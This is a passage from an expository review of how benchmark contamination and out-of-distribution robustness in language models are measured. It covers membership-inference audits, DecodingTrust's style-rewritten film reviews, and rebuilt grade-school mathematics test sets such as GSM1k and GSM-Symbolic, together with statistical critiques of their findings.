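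When both groups came from the same period, Min-K% did barely better than chance. Results were similar on the other kinds of text, with no AUC above 0.6 except on code from GitHub. Duan and colleagues suggest two reasons. A model trains on most of its text only about once, among billions of other words, so the text leaves little trace. New documents also repeat phrases from old ones, which makes seen and unseen text harder to tell apart.

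They measured this repetition as the share of a passage's seven-word sequences that occur somewhere in the training data. This overlap averaged 39.3% for unseen Wikipedia passages from the same period as the training data (32.5% by another count in the same paper) and 13.9% for later ones. When they kept only the same-period passages with an overlap of 20% or less, the AUC of Min-K% rose from 0.517 to 0.644. The attacks therefore respond to text that is unlike the training data, regardless of its date.

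Duan and colleagues could not reproduce the exact conditions of WikiMIA, so they left open whether age explains all of the earlier success. They also found that the attacks fail on near-copies. When they replaced one token of a training passage with a random token, the loss attack never classified the passage as seen, even with a threshold loose enough to flag 10% of truly unseen passages. Such a method would falsely reassure an evaluator worried about slightly reworded test questions in the training data.

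*CheckMIABench* (2026) matches seen and unseen text even more closely by using the order in which a model is trained on its data. It takes an intermediate version of Pythia and labels the passages already used in training as seen and those still to come as unseen. Blind classifiers could not separate the two groups, and no attack did significantly better than chance on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

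Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, report that a much stronger attack can succeed on pretrained models, though its AUC stays below 0.7 in practical settings. The attack requires training many reference models on similar data, which an outsider cannot do for a commercial model with a secret corpus.

How well contamination detection works also depends on the training stage. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 papers on detecting contamination, identified eight assumptions behind the methods, and tested three of those assumptions, including the one behind Min-K%. On pretraining data, the methods performed close to chance. On fine-tuning data, results varied widely, and perplexity reached an AUC of 0.994 on one medical dataset.

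Fu and colleagues also paired seen text from one domain of The Pile with unseen text from another. The AUC was high when the seen domain was easier to predict and low when it was harder, so the score depended on which domains they paired and had little to do with which text the model had seen.

### Pooling weak evidence

Evaluators usually care about a whole test set rather than a single item, so they can combine many weak signals. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference works on language models when applied to many documents at once. But combining signals also adds up any differences between the training documents and the unseen documents that have nothing to do with membership.

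Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) examined three pooled methods in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*. Across 25 models, 201 of 335 verdicts (60%) were correct. One of the methods, LLM Dataset Inference, tests whether a suspect dataset gets higher membership scores on average than a reference set that the model has not seen. Both sets have to come from the same distribution.

A benchmark's own test questions can be a poor reference set for its training questions. Zarzecki and colleagues tried using them this way on three sizes of OLMo 2, whose developers disclose its training data. The method correctly detected that all three models had trained on the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But it also wrongly reported that all three had trained on the training questions of MMLU and of DROP, a reading test. The researchers suggest that the two parts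 of a benchmark can differ in difficulty, style or construction. If even those parts are too different, comparing a set of old questions with a set of new ones is much riskier.

A pooled test can also miss real contamination. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, derive the smallest share α of seen items that a test can be expected to detect, given m items, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of success:

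α ≈ 2.486 / (e · √m)

Here e is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen scores. For Min-K% on same-period Wikipedia text, the AUC of 0.517 corresponds to an e of about 0.06 if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. The evaluator would need about 1,700 items to detect contamination even if the model had seen all of them, and about 170,000 if it had seen one in ten. LiveBench has 1,000 questions, so a finding of "no evidence of contamination" from such a test would be very weak evidence that the model hadn't seen them.

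### Newer benchmarks with the same design

Researchers continue to build and use benchmarks that separate seen from unseen text by date. Before extending membership inference to images, audio and video in *FiMMIA*, Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025) ran model-free classifiers on recent benchmarks. On WikiMIA-24, a newer edition, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.999 and the best published attack 0.998. WikiMIA-hard was a better test, with AUCs of 0.577 for the classifier and 0.640 for the attack. The attack may have scored higher there because it detected training data, or because it picked up differences in the text that a simple classifier missed.

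*Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) introduced another edition, WikiMIA-25. In September 2026, *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) used 120 seen and 120 unseen passages from WikiMIA-25 to test an attack on commercial models such as GPT-5-Chat and Claude-4.5-Haiku. A high score on such a set is hard to interpret without a text-only classifier's score on the same passages.

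### Checking a proposed test set

The same kind of classifier can help an evaluator who has collected new test questions and wants to call them out-of-distribution. The evaluator needs comparable questions from before the cutoff, ideally from the same source and in the same format. They train a simple classifier to tell old from new using only the text, then test it on held-out questions. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier found no difference.

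If the classifier succeeds, the result puts a minimum on how far apart the two distributions are. A standard measure is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For any classifier,

distance ≥ true positive rate − false positive rate

On WikiMIA, this gives a distance of at least 0.947 − 0.05, or about 0.90, ignoring sampling error. This is evidence of a shift between old and new Wikipedia event pages, which had only been assumed. For arXiv papers one month apart, the lower bound from Das and colleagues' figures is only 0.017, though the true distance may be much larger.

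Whether a high or low AUC is better depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator who compares scores on old and new questions to measure memorisation wants a low AUC, meaning that a classifier can't tell the two sets apart, because any other difference between them could also affect the scores. Shihab and colleagues require this for a valid contamination audit, and all six of their audits that drew seen and unseen text from different corpora failed the requirement. An evaluator measuring performance on unfamiliar material wants a high AUC, but the classifier should be separating the sets by differences that matter to the skill being tested.

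The words the classifier relies on help to identify those reasons. Suppose it separates old and new arithmetic problems because the new ones mention 2026 and electric scooters. The shift is measurable, but the sums may be no different. The evaluator can replace dates, names and products with neutral placeholders and retrain the classifier. If the AUC falls to about 0.5, the detectable shift was all in those details. If it stays high because the new problems involve percentages and the old ones do not, there is better reason to think the test measures generalisation.

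Some evidence suggests that the check can predict when a comparison will fail. In another method that Zarzecki and colleagues tested, a language model writes artificial text to serve as the unseen reference set. When that model was trained on only 2,000 documents, a text-only classifier separated real from artificial text with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90, and 12 of the method's 32 verdicts were right. When the model was trained on nearly all the available text, the AUCs fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and 23 verdicts were right.

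Two sets of text can differ even when a classifier finds no difference. Emelyanov and colleagues judged LAION-MI mostly free of distribution shift because their classifier identified only 1.11% of the seen items at a false positive rate of 1%. Das and colleagues had identified 8.9% on the same dataset by picking out sequences of up to five characters that occur mostly in the seen captions. The unseen captions were machine-translated into English, so stray Russian letters, for example, are rarer in them than in the seen captions. A bag-of-words classifier would also miss differences in word order, and it can miss that one set of problems requires much harder reasoning than another if both use the same vocabulary.

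The classifier is also given no information about the model. The old questions only stand in for the model's training data, which may not have included them. When a model does worse on the new set, or assigns lower probability to its wording, the classifier can't show whether memorisation of the old set is the cause.

The evaluator can rank the new questions by how confidently the classifier labels them as new, then compare the model's accuracy at the two ends of the ranking. If accuracy is the same for questions that look old and questions that look clearly new, the features the classifier detected probably have little effect on the model's performance.

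## Film reviews rewritten in the style of Shakespeare and the Bible

New text differs from old text in many ways at once, and the evaluator controls none of them. With a synthetic shift, the evaluator changes one property of existing test items and keeps the answers. *DecodingTrust*, the assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that included the news questions, did this with film reviews. Wang, Chen and colleagues argued that existing datasets were unsuitable because nobody outside OpenAI knew which writing styles the training data covered, so they rewrote ordinary reviews in styles they expected to be rare.

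They started with the 872 sentences in the development set of SST-2, a public collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They treated these as in-distribution data and made ten altered versions of each, keeping the original label.

### Changed words and changed sentences

Two of the ten versions change only individual words. One adds misspellings and extra spaces, and the other substitutes Shakespearean words, such as "doth" for "do".

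The other eight rewrite the whole sentence as a tweet, or in the style of Shakespeare, the Bible or romantic poetry, with two settings for each style. The method comes from Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, and uses two fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, one after the other. For a sentence s and a target style j,

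rewrite = gⱼ( f(s) )

The first model, f, paraphrases the sentence, removing most of its style. To build gⱼ for the Bible, Krishna and colleagues ran Bible sentences through f and trained a second model to recover the originals from the paraphrases. That model then adds biblical style to any paraphrase.

The two settings differ in how the second model chooses each word. At p = 0 it always takes the most probable word. At p = 0.6 it draws at random from the smallest set of top-ranked words whose probabilities add up to at least 0.6. If the three most probable words had probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, it would draw from the first two. Wang, Chen and colleagues expected p = 0 to stay closer to the original meaning and p = 0.6 to give a stronger style.

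One of their examples is a sentence that calls a film's emotions raw. It ends as follows in four versions:

| Version | End of the sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | "anyone who's ever had family trauma" |
| Shakespearean words | "anyone who is't 's ev'r hadst family trauma" |
| Shakespeare, p = 0 | "any man that ever hath been afeard of his own family" |
| Shakespeare, p = 0.6 | "any whose family's ever been maimed" |

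### Accuracy by style

On the original sentences, GPT-3.5 identified the sentiment correctly 88.65% of the time and GPT-4 94.38%. Misspellings and extra spaces made little difference, with accuracies of 87.39% and 93.81%. Shakespearean words lowered them to 83.26% and 92.66%. Most of the whole-sentence rewrites had a larger effect (all figures are percentages):

| Rewritten as | GPT-3.5, p = 0 | GPT-3.5, p = 0.6 | GPT-4, p = 0 | GPT-4, p = 0.6 |
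|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet | 82.00 | 80.96 | 90.37 | 90.60 |
| Shakespeare | 80.05 | 64.56 | 89.11 | 83.14 |
| Bible | 70.99 | 63.07 | 84.52 | 83.14 |
| Romantic poetry | 68.58 | 69.27 | 86.01 | 85.78 |

Wang, Chen and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 handles unusual styles better than GPT-3.5. The figures support this, since its lead grows from 6 points on the originals to 20 on the stronger Bible version. They also concluded that less common styles lower performance more, because both models did better on tweets, which are common online, than on the other three styles. This conclusion is less secure because, as with any gap between two test sets, part of the drop could come from wrong labels or from losing the benefit of memorised text.

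### Does the rewrite keep the sentiment?

A rewritten sentence keeps its original sentiment label even if the rewriting changed its meaning. One review complains that a film's humour "did n't quite engage this adult". In the stronger Bible version, the film is determined to be "a pleasure to all flesh", and the complaint becomes "that the quench not yet engaged this adult". A human reader might reasonably label this version positive, or be unable to label it at all.

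Wang, Chen and colleagues describe the rewriting methods as preserving meaning, but they mention no human check of the labels in their account of how they built the test. The nearest evidence is from Krishna and colleagues, who had people rate 150 rewrites from a different dataset, made up of lines from Shakespeare's plays and modern versions of them. The raters accepted 79.3% as paraphrases at p = 0 and 54.0% at p = 0.9, a looser setting than any in *DecodingTrust*. They did not rate outputs at p = 0.6, but an automatic similarity score fell only from 56.4 to 53.7 between p = 0 and p = 0.6. Agreement between raters was slight to moderate, and they seemed to find Shakespearean sentences harder to judge than modern ones.

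A bad paraphrase can still keep the sentiment of the original. Krishna and colleagues show one failure in which a machine made of "little straws of carbon" becomes a machine made of straw. A similar error in a film review might garble the plot without changing the verdict, but dropping a single "not" could reverse the verdict.

A rough calculation shows how much damage would be needed to explain the results. Suppose rewriting removes all trace of sentiment from a share e of the sentences, so that a model can only guess on those, and has no other effect. If the model's accuracy on the originals is a, its new accuracy is

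(1 − e) · a + e · 50%

If damage alone caused GPT-4's fall from 94.38% to 83.14% on the stronger Bible version, e would be about 25%. That much damage is conceivable given the human ratings. But the same damage would have lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same sentences only to about 79%, and it scored 63%. About 16 points of its drop must therefore have another cause, such as trouble with the style. If GPT-4 also had trouble with the style, e was below 25%, and damage explains even less of GPT-3.5's drop.

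Comparing the two sampling settings gives similar results. If the looser setting (p = 0.6) had made many more labels wrong, both models should have scored clearly lower with it in every style. On tweets and poetry, neither model lost more than about a point, which is within chance for 872 sentences. On Shakespeare, GPT-4 lost 6 points and GPT-3.5 lost 15. By the same calculation, wrong labels that lower GPT-4's score by 6 points would lower GPT-3.5's by about 5, so they probably explain less than half of GPT-3.5's 15-point drop.

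However, this comparison misses damage that occurs at both settings, and most of GPT-4's drop on the Bible versions is already there at p = 0. The tweets are a better control because they are rewritten by the same process but end up in a familiar style. GPT-4 lost about 4 points on the tweets, compared with 10 or 11 on the Bible versions. The extra 6 or 7 points might seem to measure the effect of the rarer style.

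But the rewriting models had very different amounts of training data for each style. Krishna and colleagues had 5.2 million sentences from tweets but only 34,800 from the Bible, 29,800 from romantic poetry and 27,500 from Shakespeare. The supposedly rare styles had the fewest examples, so the models may have made more mistakes in them. That could produce the same pattern of scores even if GPT-4 read biblical English perfectly well.

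The easiest way to check whether GPT-4's drop is a real weakness would be to show people a few hundred of the rewritten sentences, without the originals, and ask them for the sentiment. If people got 95% right on the Bible versions, the weakness would be real, but if they got 83%, the drop might not reflect a weakness in GPT-4 at all.

### A rare style or a rare combination

Wang, Chen and colleagues regarded the three literary styles as out-of-distribution because the styles have limited sources and are far from modern usage. But a few works can still account for a lot of text. The King James Bible and Shakespeare's plays are long out of copyright, and websites quote, explain and parody them as well as reproducing them in full. GPT-4 had probably seen a lot of this text.

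More plausibly, the combination was rare. GPT-4 had presumably seen plenty of biblical English and film reviews, but hardly any film reviews in biblical English, let alone with a request to classify their sentiment. If so, the test measures whether a model can perform a familiar task on text in a familiar style when the two seldom occur together. This kind of generalisation is worth testing, but a failure would not show that the model can't handle the style.

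A second experiment in *DecodingTrust* helps to separate these possibilities. The researchers put eight solved examples before each question, either in the original style or rewritten in the style of the test, and averaged the results of three runs. All test sentences here are the p = 0.6 versions:

| Test style | GPT-3.5: no examples | GPT-3.5: original style | GPT-3.5: matching style | GPT-4: no examples | GPT-4: original style | GPT-4: matching style |
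|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet | 80.96 | 83.45 | 83.45 | 90.60 | 93.00 | 93.16 |
| Shakespeare | 64.56 | 67.70 | 74.20 | 83.14 | 86.77 | 87.73 |
| Bible | 63.07 | 64.95 | 71.29 | 83.14 | 83.22 | 84.63 |
| Romantic poetry | 69.27 | 72.28 | 78.94 | 85.78 | 87.96 | 89.18 |

Matching examples raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 6 to 7 points more than ordinary ones in the three literary styles, but not at all on tweets. Eight example sentences can't teach a model Elizabethan English, so GPT-3.5 must already have understood more of these reviews than its scores without examples suggested. The examples may have shown it how to apply the usual task to such text, or corrected a simpler fault, such as a tendency to call every odd sentence negative. Examples can't restore sentiment that the rewriting removed, so label damage didn't cause the part of the drop that they reversed.

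GPT-4 gained only about a point when the examples matched the style of the test sentences. Even then, it scored 11 points lower on the Bible versions than on the original sentences, where it reached 95.87% with examples. This is consistent with damaged sentences causing much of the remaining drop, but eight examples may also have been too few to help with a real difficulty.

A direct test would be to ask the model to translate each rewritten review into modern English before classifying it. If that restored its accuracy, its errors would not be due to an inability to understand the style.

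The biblical sentences come from a model with 774 million parameters that imitates the style of the Bible with mixed success. When Krishna and colleagues tried the method on all eleven styles in their collection, a classifier recognised the intended style in only 48.4% of the outputs. A phrase like "the quench not yet engaged this adult" was very probably new to GPT-4, but it isn't biblical English either, so the test partly measures how well a model copes with garbled English.

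The version with only Shakespearean words avoids most of these problems, since it keeps the sentence structure and nearly all the meaning. It lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 5 points and GPT-4's by under 2 (15 of 872 sentences). This is probably the study's cleanest estimate of how archaic language affects each model, although it covers vocabulary and not syntax.

### Could the models remember the originals?

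SST-2 is part of GLUE, so its development sentences and their labels were public for years before GPT-4. If GPT-4 had memorised some of them but could not match a biblical paraphrase to the original sentence, part of the drop would come from losing the benefit of the memorised labels.

The misspelt version provides some evidence against this. Wang, Chen and colleagues used a misspelling rate of 0.2, which would alter most sentences, and GPT-4 got only five fewer right, so it can't have relied much on exact matches. It might still recognise a sentence with a few typos but not one that has been completely rewritten.

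Reviews written after the training cutoff would make a better check. An evaluator could rewrite them in the same way and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop on SST-2. If accuracy fell just as much on the new reviews, lost memorisation would not explain the SST-2 drop.

### The same test, two years later

Other evaluations have since used the rewritten reviews. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) presents a platform that runs more than 40 safety and security tests and had examined over 50 models by April 2025. Its only test of OOD robustness comes from *DecodingTrust* and has 9,592 items, matching the number of film-review prompts in the original study (872 sentences in eleven versions, including the unaltered one).

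The platform scores this test by accuracy, which combines a model's general skill with how much accuracy it loses on unusual text. GPT-4's 2023 results average 88.5% over all eleven versions, and GPT-3.5's average 76.3%. A model that scored 85% on every version would rank below GPT-4, even though it lost nothing when the style changed and GPT-4 lost up to 11 points. An evaluator who wants to measure robustness should report the drop from the original reviews alongside the average.

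Deniz and colleagues report that open models can match or exceed proprietary ones on out-of-distribution robustness. That category has only one test, so the finding may not hold for other kinds of unfamiliar data. The rewritten sentences have also been online since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MMDT*, extended the approach to models that work with images. To test image generators, they had language models rewrite 800 prompts in Shakespearean style or with rare words and sentence structures. Shakespearean style is more likely to be rare in an image generator's training data than in a language model's, because image generators learn from captioned pictures and few captions are in Elizabethan English. To test models that answer questions about pictures, they blurred or pixelated photographs, added noise to them, or made them look like oil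 paintings, watercolours or works by Van Gogh.

The overall score of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 fell by about 17%, and every generator's score fell by more than 25% on prompts about spatial relations or attributes such as colour. GPT-4o had the highest overall score among the question-answering models, and its score fell by about 16%.

These figures overstate the effect of a typical change in style, because Xu and colleagues kept only items that other models, called surrogates, got right in the original version and wrong in the altered one. This makes the benchmark difficult, but it also favours items that the alteration has made impossible to answer correctly. In a hypothetical example, a surrogate correctly answers 1,000 questions about clear photographs. Blurring the photographs makes 50 of the questions impossible for anyone to answer, and the surrogate fails those and 95 others.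 The benchmark keeps these 145 questions, so the share of impossible ones rises from 5% to 34%.

Xu and colleagues checked their data by hand, which may have removed some of these items. But they also suggest that the alterations may have made small objects harder to recognise, and accuracy on counting questions fell by about 30%. If blurring has made a bird invisible, a model that doesn't count it has not failed to generalise.

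## New versions of grade-school mathematics problems

School mathematics problems are safer to alter than film reviews, because a program can recalculate the answer after each change, while rewriting a review can change its sentiment without anyone noticing. The usual starting point is GSM8K, a public collection of about 8,500 word problems that OpenAI released in 2021 and that require only basic arithmetic. Its 1,319 test problems have been online with their answers for years, so a model's high score may come partly from memory.

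One way to make a new version of GSM8K is to have people write new problems of the same difficulty. Another is to turn the original problems into templates that a program fills with new names and numbers.

### 1,205 problems written by hand

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduces GSM1k, a test set that human annotators wrote without using language models. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve and wrote new problems with that number of steps. Other annotators then solved each draft without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed, and a quality audit removed 44 of those. The remaining problems had slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, so the researchers dropped another 170 to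 make the sizes similar.

The researchers checked in three ways whether GSM1k matches GSM8K. First, 19 people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem from sets that also held four GSM8K problems. They succeeded in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, which is within chance variation of the 20% expected from guessing. Second, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set may be slightly easier. Third, the researchers tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data is older than GSM8K, and found little difference between their scores on the two sets.

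The last two checks are fairly rough. With 14 people, the timed test could easily miss a modest difference in difficulty. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX are much weaker than the models of interest, and a model that fails nearly every problem will score similarly on both sets even if one is harder.

### Gaps by model family

Zhang, Da and colleagues tested models between April and July 2024, and the largest drop in score from GSM8K to GSM1k was about 8%. For a model that solves 80% of each set, chance could produce a gap of about 3 points. Because a small gap in one model could be due to chance, the researchers looked for patterns within model families. Nearly every version and size of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern to a lesser extent.

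The strongest models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, had little or no gap. Their developers may have removed GSM8K from the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve the problems anyway. Zhang, Da and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. If they are right, a model without a gap may still have been trained on GSM8K, because memorised answers don't raise the score of a model that can already solve the problems.

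A model that scores lower on the new problems may still do more than recite memorized answers. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, but it still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters.

These scores are now out of date, and newer models may have trained on GSM1k. The researchers kept it private at first but promised to publish it by June 2025 at the latest.

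### The likelihood of the old problems

If memorisation causes the gaps, the models with the largest gaps should assign unusually high probability to the text of the GSM8K test set. Zhang, Da and colleagues measured this by averaging token log probabilities per character, rather than per token as perplexity does. This allows a fairer comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

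Models that assigned GSM8K a higher likelihood tended to have larger gaps. The paper gives the strength of this relationship as 0.36, but calls the figure a rank correlation in one place and a squared correlation in another. A squared correlation of 0.36 would mean a correlation of 0.6. A rank correlation of 0.36, which would make the relationship weak, fits better with another rank measure in the paper, a Kendall's τ of 0.29.

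Mixtral-8x22b and the Llemma models were exceptions. Mixtral-8x22b gave GSM8K the lowest likelihood of all the models and its instruction-tuned version gave it the highest, but their gaps were similar. The Llemma models, whose training data is public, had high likelihoods and almost no gap. Their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the corpus, but these apparently did not make the test less accurate. A model trained on a lot of mathematics may also give GSM8K a high likelihood simply because it has learned how such problems are usually written.

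Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest gaps but a fairly low likelihood. It learned from a reward model trained on synthetic solution steps, and the researchers suspect this process leaked information about how to solve GSM8K problems, but not the problems themselves. Developers can also raise a model's benchmark score without any leak, by collecting training data that resembles the benchmark or by releasing the model version that scores best on it.

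### Four tests for a rebuilt test set

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (*Benchmark Inflation*, 2024) set stricter rules for deciding whether a new test set matches an old one. They call a new set that meets these rules a "retro-holdout", because it stands in for questions that the original designers could have held back. They applied the rules to TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, rather than to a mathematics test. They wrote new questions by hand to match those in its "Misconceptions" category, excluding the ones that the original designers had selected because GPT-3 got them wrong.

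The new set had to pass four statistical tests of whether the old and new questions come from the same distribution. It would fail a test if, assuming they do, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed was below 5%.

The first test compares the difficulty of old and new questions, using models trained before TruthfulQA came out. In the second, the researchers fine-tune BERT, an older language model, to tell old questions from new ones, then test it on questions it has not seen. The text-only classifiers that separated old from new Wikipedia pages in WikiMIA used the same idea. In the third, people see two old questions and one new one and try to identify the new one. The fourth uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a sentence. The researchers average the similarity between all pairs of questions in a set, then shuffle old and new questions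 together many times to see how often chance gives such an extreme average.

| Test | Result | Expected if the sets match |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, GPT-NeoX-20B | gap of 1.3 ± 2.8 points | 0 |
| Difficulty, Babbage-002 | gap of 1.2 ± 7.4 points | 0 |
| Difficulty, Davinci-002 | gap of 3.3 ± 8.0 points | 0 |
| Classifier accuracy | 53.7% ± 3.3 | 50% |
| People finding the new question | 31.3% ± 7.1 | 33.3% |

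The set also passed the embedding test, apparently by a small margin, with a reported value of 6.67% for the original questions. Haimes and colleagues then ran 20 newer models on both sets. Some scored up to 16 points lower on the new questions. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B.

Passing the tests means only that they detected no difference. With an uncertainty of 8 points for Davinci-002, they could have missed a real difference in difficulty of several points. The researchers also recommend revising the questions with tools that identify what distinguishes the new ones. A set that passes after several rounds of revision is weaker evidence than one that passes at the first attempt. Still, the largest gaps are too big for a small mismatch to explain.

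A retro-holdout is designed to have the same distribution as the original benchmark, and Haimes and colleagues explicitly exclude out-of-distribution tests from their method. GSM1k is also designed to match its original benchmark. Both measure how much a model benefits from a test being public, but they provide little evidence of how it handles unfamiliar kinds of problems.

### One problem as a template

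In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) chose 100 problems from the GSM8K test set, replaced the names and numbers with variables, and generated 50 versions of each problem. They then ran 25 models on the resulting 50 test sets of 100 problems each.

In one of the originals, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and a tube of bouncy balls, which makes 62 toys in all. The solver has to find the number of balls. With variables, the problem becomes

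balls = total − (blocks + animals + rings)

which for the original is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14. The template allows 5 to 100 for each of the first three kinds of toy, 85 to 200 balls and a total of 100 to 500. A program might pick 72 blocks, 45 animals, 38 rings and 120 balls, so that the new problem gives a total of 275 and the answer is 275 − 155 = 120. Some templates have extra conditions, for instance to make sure a division comes out as a whole number.

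Mirzadeh and colleagues also wrote harder templates with one or two more clauses, and a set called GSM-NoOp, in which they added a clause that makes no difference to the answer. A selection of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
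| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

They concluded that models imitate solution steps from their training data rather than reason formally. The irrelevant clauses are the most dramatic evidence for this, but much of the debate has been about the smaller differences between the first two columns.

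### The spread between versions

Mirzadeh and colleagues were struck by how much a model's score varied across the 50 test sets, which differed only in names and numbers. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 apart.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, replied that chance alone would produce this much variation. If a model has probability p of solving each of n problems, its score has a standard deviation of

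√( p(1 − p) / n )

For Gemma2-9b-it, with p = 0.791 and n = 100, that is 4.1 points. The observed standard deviation was only 3.0, probably because some templates are easy for the model in every version and others are always hard, which makes the total steadier. The highest and lowest of 50 scores normally lie about four and a half standard deviations apart, so a range of 12 to 15 points is unremarkable. The formula also explains why the spread grew as problems got harder, since its value is largest at p = 50% and most models' accuracy fell towards 50%.

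In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues answered that this misses their point. In their view, success should depend on understanding the problem and not on the names in it, so a model's chance of solving a renamed problem should be 1 if it solved the original and 0 if it did not. Gemma2-9b did not meet this standard even when only the names changed, so arithmetic mistakes can't fully explain the variation.

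Both arguments are sound, because they concern different claims. The spread is no larger than expected from a model that solves each problem with a certain probability. But a model that solves "Sophie's toys" and fails "Anna's toys" has not mastered the problem as Mirzadeh and colleagues require. Their standard is very strict, and people don't meet it perfectly either. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept this but believe that human variation on such easy problems is extremely small. They report no test of people on the same versions.

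### Whether the drops exceed chance

The original paper treats the drop from the first column to the second as a sign of contamination. Whether it is statistically significant depends on how one treats the score on the 100 original problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues take that score as exact and ask whether the average over the 50 new sets differs from it. For Gemma2-9b-it, the difference in units of its standard error is

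(87.0 − 79.1) / (2.99 / √50) ≈ 19

which is overwhelming. Ivanova and colleagues object that the score of 87 also involves luck, since it rests on only 100 problems. Allowing for that raises the standard error from 0.4 to about 4.1 points, and the difference becomes

(87.0 − 79.1) / 4.1 ≈ 1.9

which falls just short of the usual threshold of 1.96.

Ivanova and colleagues used a test of this second kind and found a significant drop for 3 of the 25 models (Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2) and a significant rise for Llama3-8b. The results for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b may come from a mistake in the published table. Each has exactly the same average and standard deviation on the new versions as its instruction-tuned counterpart, although the two models in each pair have quite different scores on the original problems.

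The evidence is somewhat stronger when the models are considered together. Ivanova and colleagues picked seven models from different families or developers' lines, to avoid counting near-copies, and found a general drop with a p-value of 0.047. With a selection of smaller models, the p-value was 0.078. But all the models took the same 100 original problems, so if those happened to have unusually easy numbers, every model's score would drop on the new versions.

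Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but write that extensive statistical testing would add little to the paper's main focus. This is hard to accept because they use the drop as evidence of contamination, and chance alone may explain the drop.

Treating the old and new problems as two unrelated samples wastes information, however, because each new version has an original to compare it with. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and used this pairing. If p is the probability of a correct answer, their model is

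log( p / (1 − p) ) = aₜ + b · V

where aₜ is the baseline for template t, and V is 0 for the original problem and 1 for a new version. A negative b means that new versions are harder for the language model than originals from the same template. To judge the uncertainty, the researchers refitted the equation 2,000 times on random selections of templates.

They found a significant change for 8 of the 20 models, more than Ivanova and colleagues found but far fewer than in the original paper, where every model declined. Gemma-7b was not among the eight, which supports the suspicion about the table. The other 12 may have small drops that 100 templates are too few to detect.

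### Larger numbers

Even a real drop in accuracy need not mean that the model had memorised the original problems, because the new numbers may make the arithmetic harder. They clearly do in the toy template, where the smallest values are 100 toys and 85 balls, compared with 62 toys and 14 balls in the original problem. The template therefore can't reproduce the original problem.

Ivanova and colleagues estimated the effect. They had two models add numbers of different lengths and used the results to predict how often each would get all three operations in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the predicted chances with the published ranges were

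0.949 × 0.941 × 0.920 ≈ 82.1%

and with smaller ranges that include the original values, 86.6%. The difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9. For Llama3-8b-instruct the same calculation gave a difference of only 0.8 points.

The figure for Phi-3.5-mini is probably too high, because a model that made arithmetic errors in over 13% of problems with small numbers could hardly have scored 88% on the original set, where it can also fail for other reasons. One template also can't represent all 100.

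Mirzadeh and colleagues measured arithmetic errors more directly in a different model, Gemma2-9b-it. Of the equations in its written solutions, 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. At those rates, the model would get all three equations right in a three-operation problem about 96.7% and 95.0% of the time. Harder arithmetic would then account for less than 2 of the 7.9 points the model lost.

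Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers across the whole dataset. For each problem they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in its text:

γ = Σ log₁₀ n

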